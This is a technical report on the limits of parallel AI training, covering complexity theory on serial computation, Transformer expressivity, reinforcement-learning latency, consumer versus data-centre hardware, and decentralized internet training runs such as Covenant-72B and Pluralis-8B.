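Hardware changes since the 2024 paper should raise the threshold. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack through NVLink, nine times as many as each server in the baseline. Tensor parallelism can then spread over dozens of chips without using the slower network between racks. In the simulation, NVLink between all GPUs raised the threshold for H100s to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and racks of 72 should achieve part of that gain. However, each Blackwell chip is also about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. If the network between racks does not speed up as much, the faster arithmetic will cancel some of the benefit.

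A developer who runs out of space or electricity at one site can also divide a run among several data centres. Distance then adds latency that no equipment can remove, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If two sites that far apart split every matrix between them, a model of 100 layers would need 400 exchanges per step. These would add 2 seconds to each step, a serious loss given that steps in Meta's run averaged about 4.7 seconds.

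Data parallelism suits long distances much better, since the sites have to exchange gradients only once per step. The delay would be about 10 milliseconds, or 0.2% of the step. Bandwidth would be the harder requirement. After adding up its own gradients, each site would have to send 810 gigabytes to the other. Spread over the whole step, this transfer would need a link of about 1.4 trillion bits per second in each direction. Developers can reduce the traffic by synchronising less often, which is essential over home internet connections.

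Training one model at several sites over three months need not be much less efficient than training it at one, provided that the connection between the sites is fast enough and the batch is large enough to divide among them. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters when they can no longer lengthen their runs. The largest known run in 2026, GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, still fit at one site.

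A single site may soon be large enough to test the baseline model directly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the site could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, which is close to the point where the baseline model predicts that utilisation on H100s will fall.

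## Problems that seem to require one step after another

Running totals and recurrent networks both looked serial until researchers found ways to compute them in parallel. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, provides a precise way to ask whether every problem that looks serial has a parallel method. Most researchers believe that some do not, but nobody has proved it.

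### Problems with fast parallel algorithms

The class NC contains the problems that have very fast parallel algorithms. Limaye and Husfeldt (2026), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, define it by two limits. The number of processors can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, and the running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million items, log n is about 20, so a running time of (log n)² is about 400 parallel steps.

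Adding a list of numbers in pairs easily meets both limits. So does computing the determinant of a matrix, a number that shows whether a system of linear equations has exactly one solution. This is more surprising because the usual method, Gaussian elimination, works through the matrix one column at a time.

A result from June 2026 shows that a serial algorithm can wrongly suggest a problem has to be solved one step at a time. Suppose a company has n workers and n jobs, each worker can do only some of the jobs, and we want to know whether everyone can get a suitable job. Textbook algorithms improve an assignment one pair at a time, and each improvement depends on the earlier ones. In the 1980s, researchers found a fast parallel method that uses random numbers. It makes a table of workers and jobs, puts a random number wherever a worker can do a job and zero elsewhere, and computes the determinant.

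If two workers can each do either of two jobs, the random numbers might be 3 and 7 for the first worker and 2 and 9 for the second. The determinant is 3 × 9 − 7 × 2 = 13. Each product corresponds to one complete assignment, so a nonzero result proves that an assignment exists. If the program used 1 for every number instead, the products would cancel and the determinant would be zero even though two assignments exist. *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random numbers with small matrices chosen to prevent such cancellation, which put the problem in NC after some forty years of attempts.

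Membership in NC is a poor guide to how fast a problem can be solved on a real machine. An algorithm that uses n³ processors would need 10^18 of them for a million items, far more than exist. The complexity theorist Eric Allender, commenting on Limaye and Husfeldt's article, called the result extremely interesting but saw no relevance to GPUs or machine learning.

### The hardest problems for parallel computers

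The class P contains every problem that an ordinary serial computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It includes all of NC, because one processor can do the work of many by taking their tasks in turn. No one knows whether P contains anything else.

The problems most likely to require one step after another are the P-complete problems, the problems in P into which any other problem in P can be efficiently translated. The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its wiring and inputs. Any program that runs for a polynomial number of steps can be converted into such a circuit, with each step feeding the next. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore speed up every such program, including those that programmers have failed for decades to parallelize.

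Small changes to a problem can move it across the supposed border. The maximum-flow problem is to send as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Readers of Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!* traced two results about it. If the input writes each capacity as a row of strokes, the problem is now in NC, because a program can replace a pipe of capacity 5 with five pipes of capacity 1 and solve a matching problem. If the capacities are ordinary binary numbers, the problem is P-complete, and the same replacement would turn one pipe whose capacity has 30 binary digits into about a billion pipes.

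AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so older statements about what is open need checking. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists October's main results, including a proof that random numbers add no power to computers with very little memory. In late November, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. None of these results decides whether NC equals P, and that question appears to have still been open in early December. The more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Answering it would not automatically settle whether NC equals P.

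Researchers believe that NC and P differ mainly because they have long failed to find fast parallel methods for P-complete problems. That is reasonable evidence, but its weakness became clear the same autumn, when AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain hard puzzles take to solve. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result.

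A proof that some problem in P requires one step after another would have to show that no shallow circuit of polynomial size can solve it, even with n^100 gates. Known methods fall far short of this. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that no one had proved until November 2026 that a problem of a certain basic kind needs more than a constant times n gates. The new bound is n times a power of log n.

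### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours.

| Left, own and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the pattern grows to the left: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001. A computer can update all the cells in a row at once, but it can't update a cell until it has at least the nearby cells from the previous row. The obvious method for finding a cell in row 1,000 therefore takes 1,000 rounds.

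Some automata can be run without computing every step. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After two steps, its value depends in the same way on the cells two places to either side, after four steps on the cells four places to either side, and so on for each power of two. A program can therefore reach row 1,000 in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 rows.

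Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone will. With a suitable first row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so predicting it is P-complete. A general shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore give a shortcut for every problem in P.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) overstates the case when it says that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. A cell's value seven rows ahead depends on only 15 cells in the current row, so a program could store the answers for all 32,768 combinations in a table and jump seven rows at a time, reaching row 1,000 in 143 rounds. But each extra row in the jump makes the table four times larger, and a jump of 20 rows would need about 2.2 trillion entries.

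Inherently serial problems can also make use of many processors. Simulating a million cells for 1,000 rows takes a billion updates but only 1,000 rounds, so up to a million processors could share the work. Similarly, a training run takes a long series of gradient steps, but many processors can share the work within each step. P-completeness makes it unlikely that anyone can reduce the number of rounds to a power of a logarithm, but it doesn't similarly limit the amount of work done in each round.

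### What one pass through a Transformer can compute

A Transformer with 96 layers performs 96 successive layer computations on a text of any length. Each computation covers all positions at once, so developers can train the model efficiently. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this parallelism also limits what a single pass can do.

They showed that a circuit of threshold gates can imitate the network. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Attention combines information from all positions by adding up a long list of numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of levels. Each layer of the network therefore takes a fixed number of levels, and the number of layers is also fixed, so the depth of the circuit does not grow with the length of the text. The problems that such circuits can solve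 with polynomially many gates form the class TC⁰, which lies inside NC.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This is realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of 2,048 tokens is 11 and real networks use about 16 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone uses.

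If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no fixed Transformer can solve every case of a P-complete problem in one pass. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is deduction from rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", where reaching each conclusion may require the one before it. Even this much weaker assumption, that TC⁰ is smaller than P, has been hard to prove in full. As of October 2025, nobody could rule out that TC⁰ circuits solve some enormously harder problems if designers may choose a separate circuit for each input length by any method (Computational Complexity, 2025).

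Merrill and Sabharwal then proposed a more speculative idea, the parallelism tradeoff, which holds that any design as easy to run in parallel as the Transformer should have similar limits. The property that allows training at massive scale would then also restrict what the model can express. They add that this restriction could help a network learn by leaving fewer wrong solutions available, though they have no evidence for this.

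Later theoretical results fit the idea. Linear state-space models can also solve only problems in TC⁰. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems outside it. Gonzalez showed that Newton's method evaluates many of these networks in few parallel rounds, but only those in which small disturbances fade. If NC and P differ, a network that always runs this quickly in parallel cannot solve P-complete problems either.

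The theorem applies only to texts beyond some unspecified length, and for many tasks that length is enormous. For example, complexity theorists believe that tracking five cups through a series of rearrangements lies outside TC⁰. But a program can handle 1,000 rearrangements in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Doubling the number of rearrangements adds only one round, so 96 layers are enough to do this task for any text that a model will ever process.

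A model would run out of layers much sooner on Rule 110. A layer with about 50,000 internal units, a normal size for a large model, could in principle store the table for jumps of seven rows, so 96 such layers would reach row 672. The model would need more layers or much wider ones to go further in one pass.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal exclude models that read their own output. This exception is important because when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), every new token goes through all the layers and can use the tokens before it. A model with 96 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs 960,000 successive layer computations instead of 96. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a Transformer allowed to write a polynomial number of tokens can solve every problem in P.

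For Rule 110, the model could write out each row in full. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above, which attention can look up, so each pass needs little computation. Chain of thought makes serial problems solvable in this way, but it also makes the model do work one step at a time that could be done in parallel. For 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells, the model writes a million tokens one after another, while an ordinary program could update all the cells in a row at once and finish in 1,000 rounds.

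Repeating the same layers several times before producing each token adds depth with fewer resources. For some problems believed to lie outside TC⁰, such as following the five cups, it is enough for the number of repetitions to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues generalize from these results to propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which is that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, requires more successive steps and not just more parallel computation. They object to the habit of reporting a model's computation as a single number of FLOP, because this treats a wide, shallow calculation and a narrow, deep one as equivalent.

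The argument is strongest for physical simulation. Researchers showed decades ago that idealised billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can simulate any computer, so predicting their positions is at least as hard as predicting Rule 110. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the physical errors in AI-generated video. If a model doesn't keep track of a ball while it is hidden behind a box, it has to work through all the intervening collisions to show where the ball comes out.

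The theory is less convincing for mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues compare a school word problem to a circuit, with each quantity calculated from earlier ones, and circuit evaluation is P-complete. But a school problem has perhaps half a dozen steps, far fewer than a large model has layers. P-completeness concerns what happens as problems grow, so it cannot explain why problems this small are difficult.

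They also cite experiments by other groups that support the same conclusion. On four mathematics benchmarks, models that wrote longer chains of reasoning did better than models that used the same number of tokens for several shorter attempts and took a majority vote. On a test of graduate-level science questions, voting stopped helping while longer reasoning continued to raise accuracy. In a simulated walking task, a control network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had over 100 times as many parameters in its main matrices.

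Majority voting is a weak form of parallel work, though, because the attempts share no information until the votes are counted. A group of models that divided a problem into parts and exchanged partial results would be a harder test for the hypothesis. The walking experiment shows that depth was a better use of parameters in one type of network, possibly because deeper networks learn more useful features.

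Liu and colleagues acknowledge the main theoretical limits of their argument. It assumes that NC and P differ, and it covers only the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases that arise in practice may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A weather forecaster, for instance, needs to know the chance of rain, not the position of every molecule. The researchers call for experiments that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks, which would be much better evidence than worst-case theory.

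### Why diffusion models gain little from more steps

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and some text, start with random noise and remove it over many steps, each working on the result of the previous one. Liu and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the extra steps add almost no ability to do serial computation. If the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps.

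The proof starts from the known result that the gap between a model's output after T steps and its output after unlimited steps shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output. If d stays fixed as the question gets longer, a fixed number of steps is enough to reach any given accuracy. Since each step is a pass through a network of fixed depth, the whole computation also has fixed depth.

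Results from real models are consistent with this. Image quality stops improving at around 300 steps, and one text model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. Developers can retrain some models to need only one to four steps without losing much quality.

However, the theorem does not cover outputs that grow with the size of the problem, such as a long chain of reasoning written by a diffusion model. It therefore leaves open whether such a model could solve serial problems. The theorem also assumes that training has taught the network to remove noise accurately.

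### Hardware for serial work

Liu and colleagues want hardware designers to build processors that have faster clocks and move less data. Clock speeds are unlikely to rise much, for the same reasons they stopped rising around 2005. Moving data faster is more promising, because most of the time it takes a model to generate text is currently spent moving data.

A server with eight H100s running a model of 405 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has to read all 405 gigabytes from memory to produce one token. This takes about 15 milliseconds at the chips' combined bandwidth, while the arithmetic for that token would take about 0.05 milliseconds. Generating many texts at once lets the chips use each read for many tokens, but it doesn't make any single text finish sooner.

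Liu and colleagues give the Cerebras CS-3 as an example of suitable hardware. Its processor is an entire silicon wafer with memory on the wafer itself, so the arithmetic units can reach data much faster. Adding ordinary GPUs also shortens the reading time, because each chip holds a smaller share of the parameters, but delays between chips soon take up most of the time. A pass through 96 layers with two matrix multiplications each takes at least 1.7 milliseconds at the 9 microseconds per multiplication that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed.

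Speculative decoding can sometimes reduce the wait for a large model to generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the first four predictions are right, the large model confirms four tokens in about the time it needs to generate one. This helps most with predictable text and least with reasoning whose steps are hard to predict.

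### What this means for training

The theorems about Transformers apply to trained models. Liu and colleagues tried to prove a similar result about training but could not, and nobody has shown that training requires a long series of gradient steps.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model can process a whole passage at once. When the model has to write the text itself, it works one token at a time, which takes far more successive steps. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers and a passage of 32,768 tokens. In pretraining, the forward pass takes 96 successive layer computations, while writing the passage takes 3,145,728.

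Reinforcement learning makes this slower process part of training. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a program scores the result. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model has to write each attempt token by token before the program can score it. Many attempts can run in parallel, just as a batch holds many examples, but running more of them doesn't make any single attempt finish sooner.

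If every update waits for the longest attempt in its batch, generation alone sets a minimum duration for the run. The table gives this minimum for 1,000 updates, at the speed of the eight-GPU server and at the latency limit of 1.7 milliseconds per token.

| Tokens in the longest attempt | Minimum at 15 ms per token | Minimum at 1.7 ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 5.7 days | 16 hours |
| 100,000 | 17 days | 2 days |
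| 1,000,000 | 174 days | 20 days |

By comparison, pretraining the largest Llama 3 model would take just over an hour at the latency limit. An agent also has to wait for the software it uses. A programming task with 100 consecutive one-minute test runs takes at least 100 minutes, however fast the model writes.

Uneven lengths waste further time. If the average attempt has 8,000 tokens and the longest has 32,768, the server's slots are in use only 24% of the time, because most attempts finish early and their slots stay empty until the longest one ends. Long attempts also need more memory for their stored keys and values, so fewer can share a server.

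Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting. As soon as one attempt ends, the server starts another, while other chips update the parameters using finished attempts. In this example, starting attempts this way could produce up to about four times as many per hour. The gain would be smaller if the attempts were closer in length, or if the chips that update the parameters could not keep up.

The drawback is that the model learns partly from attempts by its earlier versions. At 15 milliseconds per token, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes about eight minutes, so a program that updates the parameters every two minutes changes them four times before the attempt ends. Hogwild had the same problem on a much shorter timescale. If the developer lets each attempt span four updates instead of one, the minimum times in the table fall to a quarter. More updates per attempt would lower them further,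 but eventually the attempts become too outdated to be useful.

Developers can also shorten the chain of sequential steps by changing the task. Liu and colleagues mention estimating an attempt's value from its first part, without finishing it. The program can then learn from the first 10,000 tokens of a million-token attempt, at the risk of rewarding a promising start that would have led to failure.

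## What the processors in consumer devices can contribute

Phones, laptops and gaming PCs contain parallel processors too, and most of them sit idle for much of the day. In 2012, two gaming cards were enough to train the best image-recognition network in the world. The largest training runs now use more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but several groups have trained smaller language models over the internet, partly because they hope to use idle hardware in people's homes.

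### The parallel hardware in phones and PCs

AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop processor from 2024, has 16 cores, each with two 512-bit vector units that can multiply and add. At five billion clock cycles per second, its peak speed on 32-bit numbers is about 5 trillion FLOP/s (16 cores × 2 units × 16 numbers × 2 operations × 5 billion cycles per second). The GPU on a gaming card is much faster. Phones and ordinary laptops contain smaller GPUs, which share the device's main memory.

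Many new devices also have a neural processing unit, or NPU, a block of matrix circuits for running trained networks on very little power. NPUs mostly work on 8-bit whole numbers, so manufacturers rate them in operations per second instead of FLOP/s. They are poorly suited to training because it changes each parameter by tiny amounts, which can be lost in rounding to 8 bits. For example, if a parameter can only take values 0.01 apart, adding 0.001 leaves it unchanged after rounding.

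| Device | Processor | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Memory | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor | AMD Ryzen 9 9950X | 5 (32-bit) | The PC's own, often 32 GB | $649 |
| Gaming card | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 209 (16-bit) | 32 GB | $1,999 |
| Laptop | NPU that meets Microsoft's Copilot+ minimum | 40 (8-bit) | 16 GB or more | From $999 |
| Phone | NPU in Apple's iPhone 16 Pro | 35 (8-bit) | 8 GB | $999 |

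The last two prices are for the whole device. Of the four, only the gaming card comes close to a data-centre chip.

### A gaming card against a data-centre GPU

The H100's specifications in the next table come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and its price from Epoch AI.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 | $26,000 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 209 | 989 |
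| FLOP/s per dollar | 105 billion | 38 billion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 1,792 | 3,350 |
| Link to other GPUs, GB per second each way | 64 | 450 |
| Rated power, watts | 575 | 700 |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 gaming card provides 2.75 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100. The newer GB200 narrows the gap, at about 67 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Shops often charge more than the launch price for gaming cards, but the RTX 5090 would have to cost about $3,100 to lose its advantage over the GB200, and about $5,500 to lose it over the H100.

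Nvidia limits the matrix circuits in its gaming cards to half speed when they add up products at 32-bit precision, as they usually do in training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) lists the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card built on the same chip design as the RTX 5090, at 504 trillion FLOP/s. The workstation card also has three times the memory of the RTX 5090 and costs several times as much.

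Memory is a bigger obstacle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the memory for training a model of 70 billion parameters at 560 gigabytes, or 8 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 4 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. Many developers store those averages at 32 bits, which raises the total to 840 gigabytes. Even 560 gigabytes would fill 18 gaming cards, though it fits in one server with eight H100s. The intermediate results of each layer take additional memory.

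The 18 cards would still cost much less than the server, but they have to exchange data constantly. They have no NVLink, so they communicate through the PC's expansion slots, a link a seventh as fast as the H100's. Because the gaming card also computes more slowly, it needs less data per second, and its link is only about a third slower than the H100's relative to arithmetic speed. The larger difficulty is that ordinary PCs have room for only one or two such cards at full link speed, so a big group has to communicate over a network.

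The gaming card loses its price advantage over an H100 running at 40% of its peak when the card's utilisation drops below about 15%. Against a GB200 at 40% of its peak, the threshold is about 26%.

Electricity costs remove much of the gaming card's remaining advantage. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, running an RTX 5090 at full power for four years costs about $3,400, more than the card itself. Running an H100 for the same period costs about $4,200, a small addition to its price. Including electricity, a dollar buys about 39 billion FLOP/s on the gaming card and 33 billion on the H100. Data centres also usually pay less for power than households do.

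Nvidia has also used its licences to keep the consumer and data-centre markets apart. In late 2017 it changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards to prohibit their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The restriction applied to the software, but the cards are of little use without the driver. Anyone planning a data centre full of gaming cards would need to check the current driver licence.

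### How much computation consumer devices hold

Nobody counts the world's consumer processors, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. Manufacturers shipped 1.27 billion smartphones in 2025 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). The market researcher IDC expects shipments of 1.09 billion in 2026 (东方财富网, *IDC：预计2026年全球智能手机出货量下降12.6% 2027年进一步下降12.6%*, 2026). IDC also forecasts shipments of 255 million PCs in 2026, a fall of 13.9%, which implies about 296 million in 2025. The two years together come to about 2.4 billion phones and 550 million PCs.

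We assume that the GPU in an average phone can do 2 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and that an average PC can do 10 trillion, because a minority of PCs have gaming cards. Either average could easily be three times too high or too low. The phones add up to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s and the PCs to slightly more, for a total of about 10^22. The total leaves out older devices, games consoles and cards sold separately.

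For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI accelerators at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That figure is a year old, and in the last quarter of 2025 buyers spent about $60 billion on accelerators, enough for the equivalent of four or five million H100s. If they merely kept up that pace in 2026, the stock has roughly doubled, to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

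On these assumptions, accelerators have about three times the combined speed of all the phones and PCs sold in the past two years, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out rough equality. The consumer total is also spread over three billion devices, which matters more for training. A phone has little memory, and it cannot sustain its peak speed because it can shed only a few watts of heat for long periods. The usable part of the total is mostly in gaming PCs.

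### Why pooling the devices is hard

Suppose some gaming PCs train a model with 10 billion parameters by data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on each machine. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits. Sending it over a link of 100 megabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. Sending it between two GPUs in an H100 server takes 0.04 seconds. Over a run of 100,000 steps, sending gradients over the 100-megabit link would alone take five years.

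Uploads over typical home connections are slower still, at around 60 megabits per second according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated that exchanging 32-bit gradients at that speed would take 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model.

The machines in the example also have too little memory to train the model. At 8 bytes per parameter, training takes 80 gigabytes, two and a half times the memory of an RTX 5090. Either each participant would need several large GPUs, or the participants would have to split the model among themselves and exchange results even more often.

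Home computers also join and leave during training. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per GPU every six years. In their own run over the internet, volunteers' machines left 607 times in about five weeks. Around 60 were connected at a time, so the average stay was between three and four days. At that rate, a program that stops whenever one machine leaves would make almost no progress.

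Finally, the organiser has to trust results from strangers, who might send false updates to sabotage the model or copy someone else's work to collect a reward. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called Gauntlet. A checking program applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small sample of text. It also compares the update's effect on text assigned to that participant with its effect on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant probably did not do the assigned work and gets a negative score. In the paper's training run, an average of 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the program used updates from about 17. Some of the rest failed the checks, and others were left out because the program accepted at most 20 participants per round.

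### Many local steps, then one exchange

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces communication by letting each participant take many gradient steps alone. All participants start with the same parameters. Each trains its copy on different text, perhaps for 100 steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The participants average these changes, apply the average to the starting parameters, and begin the next round from the result.

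If a parameter starts at 5.0 and two participants move it to 4.6 and 4.8, the movements are −0.4 and −0.2. The average is −0.3, so both continue from 4.7. The program can also scale the average before applying it. Lidin and colleagues used the plain average for most of their run, but multiplied it by 0.65 when the loss stopped falling near the end.

DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, which cut traffic by a factor of 500. Unlike in ordinary training, however, the copies diverge during these steps, and part of their progress cancels out when they are averaged. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much arithmetic as a single data centre. That extrapolation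 goes far beyond the experiments, but even a much smaller penalty would cancel the saving from cheap hardware.

Later methods also shrink each exchange. INTELLECT-1, a training run by Prime Intellect, sent its updates as 8-bit numbers. Streaming DiLoCo uses 4-bit numbers and sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. SparseLoCo, used to train Covenant-72B, divides each matrix of changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The participant saves the unsent changes and adds them to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

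The table applies these settings to the 10-billion-parameter model on a 100-megabit-per-second link. It includes only the time a participant needs to upload its own update.

| Method | Size of each update | Upload time | Local steps per exchange | Upload time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 16-bit | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 1 | 27 minutes |
| DiLoCo, 16-bit | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 500 | 3.2 seconds |
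| INTELLECT-1's settings | 10 GB | 13 minutes | 100 | 8 seconds |
| Covenant-72B's settings | 0.27 GB | 22 seconds | 30 | 0.7 seconds |

In Covenant-72B's method, every participant downloads every other participant's update. This takes about 7 minutes per round with 20 participants and would take two and a half days with 10,000, so the method suits a few well-equipped participants better than a large number of home computers.

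Google continues to develop DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version meant to keep a training run going when hardware fails. According to Epoch AI, large companies study these methods partly for that purpose and partly to use older chips.

### Training runs over the internet

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute, FLOP | Hardware |
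|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants per round, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 volunteers' machines and 44 of the organiser's |

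The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, took about 2,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B and 30,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

The models vary widely in quality. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a test with four possible answers to each question. Lidin and colleagues measured 24.2% for Consilience, 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 67.1% for Covenant-72B. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6%. Training over the internet can therefore produce a competent model, about three years behind the leading ones. Nous Research, which developed Consilience, describes that run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as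 proof that the method works at scale, and announces a move to training several models in parallel with more emphasis on quality.

The Covenant-72B participants spent little time communicating. They alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the GPUs were training for 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was 82%. But the 70 seconds is inconsistent with the network speeds that Lidin and colleagues report, which are at most 110 megabits per second for each participant's uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a participant would need 143 seconds to upload an update for 72 billion parameters, which is about 16 billion bits, and about 10 minutes to download the other participants' updates. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. In that case, the run needed far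 better connections than most homes have.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the network training Covenant-72B was achieving 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. The settings in the final paper imply only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is closer to 4,000 times less than that data centre. At those settings, each participant processed about 393,000 tokens every 40 seconds, using a little under a quarter of the peak speed of its B200 GPUs.

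The first three runs provide little evidence about consumer devices. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used the same chips as data centres, in servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. These two runs showed that owners of such servers can cooperate over the internet, which is useful because many accelerators are idle at times and even the largest data centre has less than 2% of the world's stock of them.

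### A run on gaming and workstation cards

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026 with a system called Agora. Some volunteers' graphics cards had only 24 gigabytes of memory, too little for a full copy of the model, so Agora split the model into seven pipeline stages and each machine held only one. Because of this split, no volunteer ever has the whole model, which Pluralis hopes will let contributors own it collectively and earn money from it.

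Pipeline parallelism normally sends too much data for a home connection. This model's stages pass each token along as a list of 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens takes 671 megabits at 32 bits per number. Sending that over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes more than 3 seconds, but a typical machine in the middle of the pipeline needed about 0.3 seconds to process the passage.

Agora reduces the data sent between machines about a hundredfold by changing the model. Each layer can add only combinations of about 50 fixed patterns to a token's list of 5,120 numbers. A machine therefore sends only the amount of each pattern, and the next machine rebuilds the full list exactly. This restriction makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters where an ordinary model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

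Several machines hold copies of each stage and must keep them similar. Each machine takes its own gradient steps, and every 20 steps the machines average 5% of the parameters, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The exchange runs in the background. If a machine has taken more steps by the time the average arrives, it keeps those updates and adds only the correction.

Although volunteers joined and left constantly, the run processed about 170,000 tokens per second for most of its 40 days. Its loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference used the same restricted model and the same partial averaging, so the comparison shows only that unreliable machines and slow links added little to the loss. It does not measure how much the restricted model and partial averaging affected the loss.

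For each unit of peak speed, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s, which is impressive for machines spread across the internet. But its total throughput was small, equal to that of about 26 H100s. Renting those for 40 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $75,000.

The run also relied less on home computers than the description "predominantly consumer GPUs" suggests. Of the 330 machines that volunteers contributed, 55% had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, about 40% of the connected machines had gaming cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, at least ten times as much as a normal gaming PC, so most of the machines were probably servers.

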